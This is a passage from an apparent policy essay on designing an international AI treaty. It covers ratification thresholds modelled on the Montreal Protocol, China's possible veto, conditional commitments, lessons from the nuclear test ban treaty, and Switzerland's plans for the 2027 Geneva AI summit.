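Under the Montreal rule, the United States and any ten other countries could bring the treaty into force, and China could neither stop it nor be sure of influencing it. Countries other than China have about 85 per cent of the computing power, so any higher threshold would require China's ratification. The choice between 67 and 90 per cent is therefore part of the old dispute about China's seat.

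The result also depends on what the negotiators measure. China has a modest share of the world's AI computing power but makes many of the best open-weight models. If a treaty about open releases counted downloads instead of supercomputers, China might hold a veto even with a two-thirds threshold. Chemical consumption was a fairly natural measure for the ozone treaty, but AI has no equally natural one. Each government would presumably favour the measure that made it look important.

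Long lists of required states are risky even when nearly all the states are cooperative. If each had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all would ratify would be about 46 per cent for 15 states and only about 10 per cent for 44. In practice the chances are not independent, because rivals watch each other. One ratification can prompt another, but states can also all wait for someone else to ratify first.

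Still, states may promise more when their promises depend on a rival's. In the five-state example, the four keener states would accept only a 3 if they feared falling behind an unconstrained rival. They could sign a 6 without that fear if it took effect only once the rival had also ratified. A conditional treaty might suit a limit on the pace of AI development, such as the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei suggested. An American government could ratify the limit first and lose nothing if China never did.

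This kind of rule also discourages free-riding, which is why Gilligan's model assumes it. His fifth state signs because its loss is about 0.74 as a member but would be 4 without any treaty. The rule is less effective when holdouts are less afraid of having no treaty, as with the test ban treaty. India, Pakistan and North Korea tested nuclear weapons after 1996, and several other governments seem content to promise restraint without ratifying.

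The test ban treaty still had some success. Governments set up a commission to prepare for it, and the commission built a worldwide network of roughly 300 monitoring stations and laboratories that detects nuclear explosions. From 1999 to 2023, only North Korea carried out nuclear tests. An AI treaty could likewise include provisions that take effect at once, such as incident reports and work on verification, while a limit on development takes effect only after both powers join.

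The Montreal Protocol had two further features that explain some of its reputation. First, members could not import the controlled chemicals from non-members. The American negotiator Richard Benedick said this was meant to keep outsiders from "enjoying competitive advantages". *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* counts 151 states that joined after 1989, and cites both research crediting the trade rules with persuading some of them to join and a study that disputes this. Second, two-thirds of the members could tighten existing limits for everybody, including those who had voted against, according to the same paper.

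A power like that would solve the problem of rules that are hard to update. A treaty could set severe-risk thresholds in an annex, and a large majority could revise them as models improved, without waiting for the most reluctant member. It is also the feature Washington and Beijing would be least likely to accept. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, and no Chinese government would want 11 like-minded states to set limits for Chinese companies. Negotiators could require the majority to include both powers, but that would give each of them a veto again.

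### What Switzerland is planning

The next summit will take place at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss communications office's page *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (BAKOM, 2026) lists its theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and its two priorities as AI as a driver of prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. The Swiss government (Federal Council, 2026) appointed Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to prepare the summit and expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs.

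Both the Federal Council and BAKOM list governments, international organisations, researchers, companies and civil society as participants, but neither names any states, so it is unclear whether the United States and China will send anyone, or at what level. The Swiss evidently want breadth. In ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026), officials linked the summit's name to inclusivity and neutrality. According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), the minister Albert Rösti said in July that one of Switzerland's main subjects would be everyone's participation in AI, including that of developing countries.

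No inner track for advanced AI has been announced, and the stated priorities do not include the overdue thresholds. The Federal Council wants "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches", which could describe almost any outcome. Gerhard Andrey, a member of the Swiss parliament, seems to have seen this danger when he wrote in *Parldigi direkt*, a column published in November, that the summit must not end with just a nice group photograph (Andrey, 2026).

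Some conditions for a more ambitious meeting already exist, though. Velasco and colleagues recommended neutral venues because the major AI powers can attend them more easily, and American and Chinese officials held their first AI talks in Geneva. But Switzerland is not on the memo's Track 1 list, so it could not have hosted under the memo's rules. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, as Swissinfo (2026) reported when Switzerland announced its own summit, and the Swiss president said he looked forward to working with the Emirates. India, Switzerland and the Emirates could already act as the memo's troika.

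The Swiss are also holding preparatory events, called the Road to Geneva, which are open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. A smaller group of governments could meet alongside these events to draft a list of reportable incidents or terms for delaying open-weight releases. They would have to begin soon, since the Paris and New Delhi texts were nearly final before those summits opened.
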